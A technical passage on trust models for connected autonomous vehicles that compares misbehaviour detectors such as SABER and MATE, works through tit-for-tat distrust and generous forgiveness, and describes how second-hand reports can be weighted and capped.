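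MATE and SABER used different fixed trust thresholds, 0.8 and 0.1, which could have favoured either system. A fairer measure is the chance that a randomly chosen attacker has a lower trust value than a randomly chosen honest vehicle, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. For vehicles that share object lists, SABER scored 0.98 when attackers hid objects and 0.96 when they invented them, while MATE scored 0.94 and 0.53. LUCIA, a defence that compares the shared data directly, did better than SABER against an attack that altered the attacker's entire shared map.

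SABER needs several frames of evidence to detect an attacker. With shared object lists, it caught 1% of the vehicles that reported a nonexistent object for five frames, 27% at seven frames and 100% at ten. An attacker can also switch targets before enough evidence builds up, or falsely claim that an object is out of its view, a tactic the tests excluded. If only one honest vehicle can see the disputed spot, SABER may be unable to tell which of the two reports is false.

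A merging vehicle could borrow SABER's idea of an opportunity to give evidence and update a partner's trust value only when cooperative and uncooperative drivers would act differently.

### Distrust without malice

Two honest vehicles can also come to distrust each other. When one hesitates and does not open a gap, its neighbour may record this as a refusal.

Suppose two CAVs travel side by side in a slow queue and repeatedly need space from each other. Each makes room if it judged that the other did so at the previous step, and otherwise stays guarded. Trust-MARL's published settings also produce this strict copying of the partner's last move.

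| Step | Vehicle A | Vehicle B | What each records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Makes room | Makes room | A misses B's braking and records a refusal |
| 2 | Guarded | Makes room | A misses B's braking again, and B correctly records a refusal |
| 3 | Guarded | Guarded | Both correctly record a refusal |
| 4 | Guarded | Guarded | Both record another refusal, and nothing changes until the next error |

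If A had made only the first mistake, the vehicles would have taken turns being guarded. Either pattern continues until another error occurs. When each vehicle is equally likely to misread cooperation and refusal, in the long run both make room in only a quarter of the steps. Better sensors only delay this outcome.

The remedy is to forgive some refusals, a strategy game theorists call "generous tit for tat". In the next table, each vehicle misjudges the other 5% of the time, and after recording a refusal it still makes room with some probability.

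| Chance of forgiving a refusal | Steps in which both make room | Steps in which it makes room for a partner that always refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 5% |
| 10% | 58% | 15% |
| 33% | 84% | 37% |

Forgiveness restores cooperation between honest vehicles, but it also lets a bully gain more. The vehicle can limit the damage by forgiving only when a mistake would have minor consequences, for example with 200 m of lane left but not with 40 m. At a single merge, forgiveness is not enough, because two vehicles that both make room still have to decide who goes first.

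The punishing car in Cooper and colleagues' game always punished bullying after a single instance. The game gave the car exact positions, so it never punished anyone by mistake. A real car that misread one approach would block an innocent driver for 18 seconds, and that driver might well retaliate.

### Reports from other vehicles

Vehicles that meet only once have little time to judge each other, but reports from others can add evidence. A CAV that has just merged could tell the one behind it on the ramp whether a particular main-lane car made room. Shahariar and Phillips note that roadside units can often judge such reports better than passing vehicles because they stay in place and collect more reports. They warn that gathering recommendations adds radio traffic and can delay a decision, which matters when the ramp vehicle has only a few seconds.

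A vehicle that reports on another car may be wrong or lying, so the vehicle receiving the report should scale it down by its trust in the sender. Suppose a CAV reports that it judged a main-lane car cooperative all eight times. The ramp vehicle multiplies the eight by its trust in the CAV's reports, adds the result to its own count of cooperative judgements for that car and calculates the trust value as before.

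| Trust in the sender's reports | Trust in the main-lane car | After the ramp vehicle sees three refusals itself |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.56 |
| 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.31 |
| 0, the same as no report | 0.50 | 0.20 |

With a fully trusted sender, the main-lane car keeps a trust value of 0.69 even after the ramp vehicle has seen it refuse three times. Scaling by trust also fails when many senders collude, because ten senders with a trust value of 0.1 each carry as much weight as one fully trusted sender. An attacker who can register fake vehicles can create as many senders as it needs. Capping the total weight of second-hand evidence solves both problems. If that evidence can count for no more than two of the ramp vehicle's own judgements, the main-lane car starts at no more than 0.75 and falls to 0.43 after the three refusals.

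Trust in a vehicle's reports should be separate from trust in its driving, because a car that readily makes room may still have a faulty sensor. A vehicle merging from a ramp can build trust in another vehicle's reports by checking earlier ones against what it later sees. Even an accurate report that a driver refused to yield may be weak evidence about that driver, who may have had no room to slow down for the vehicle that sent the report.
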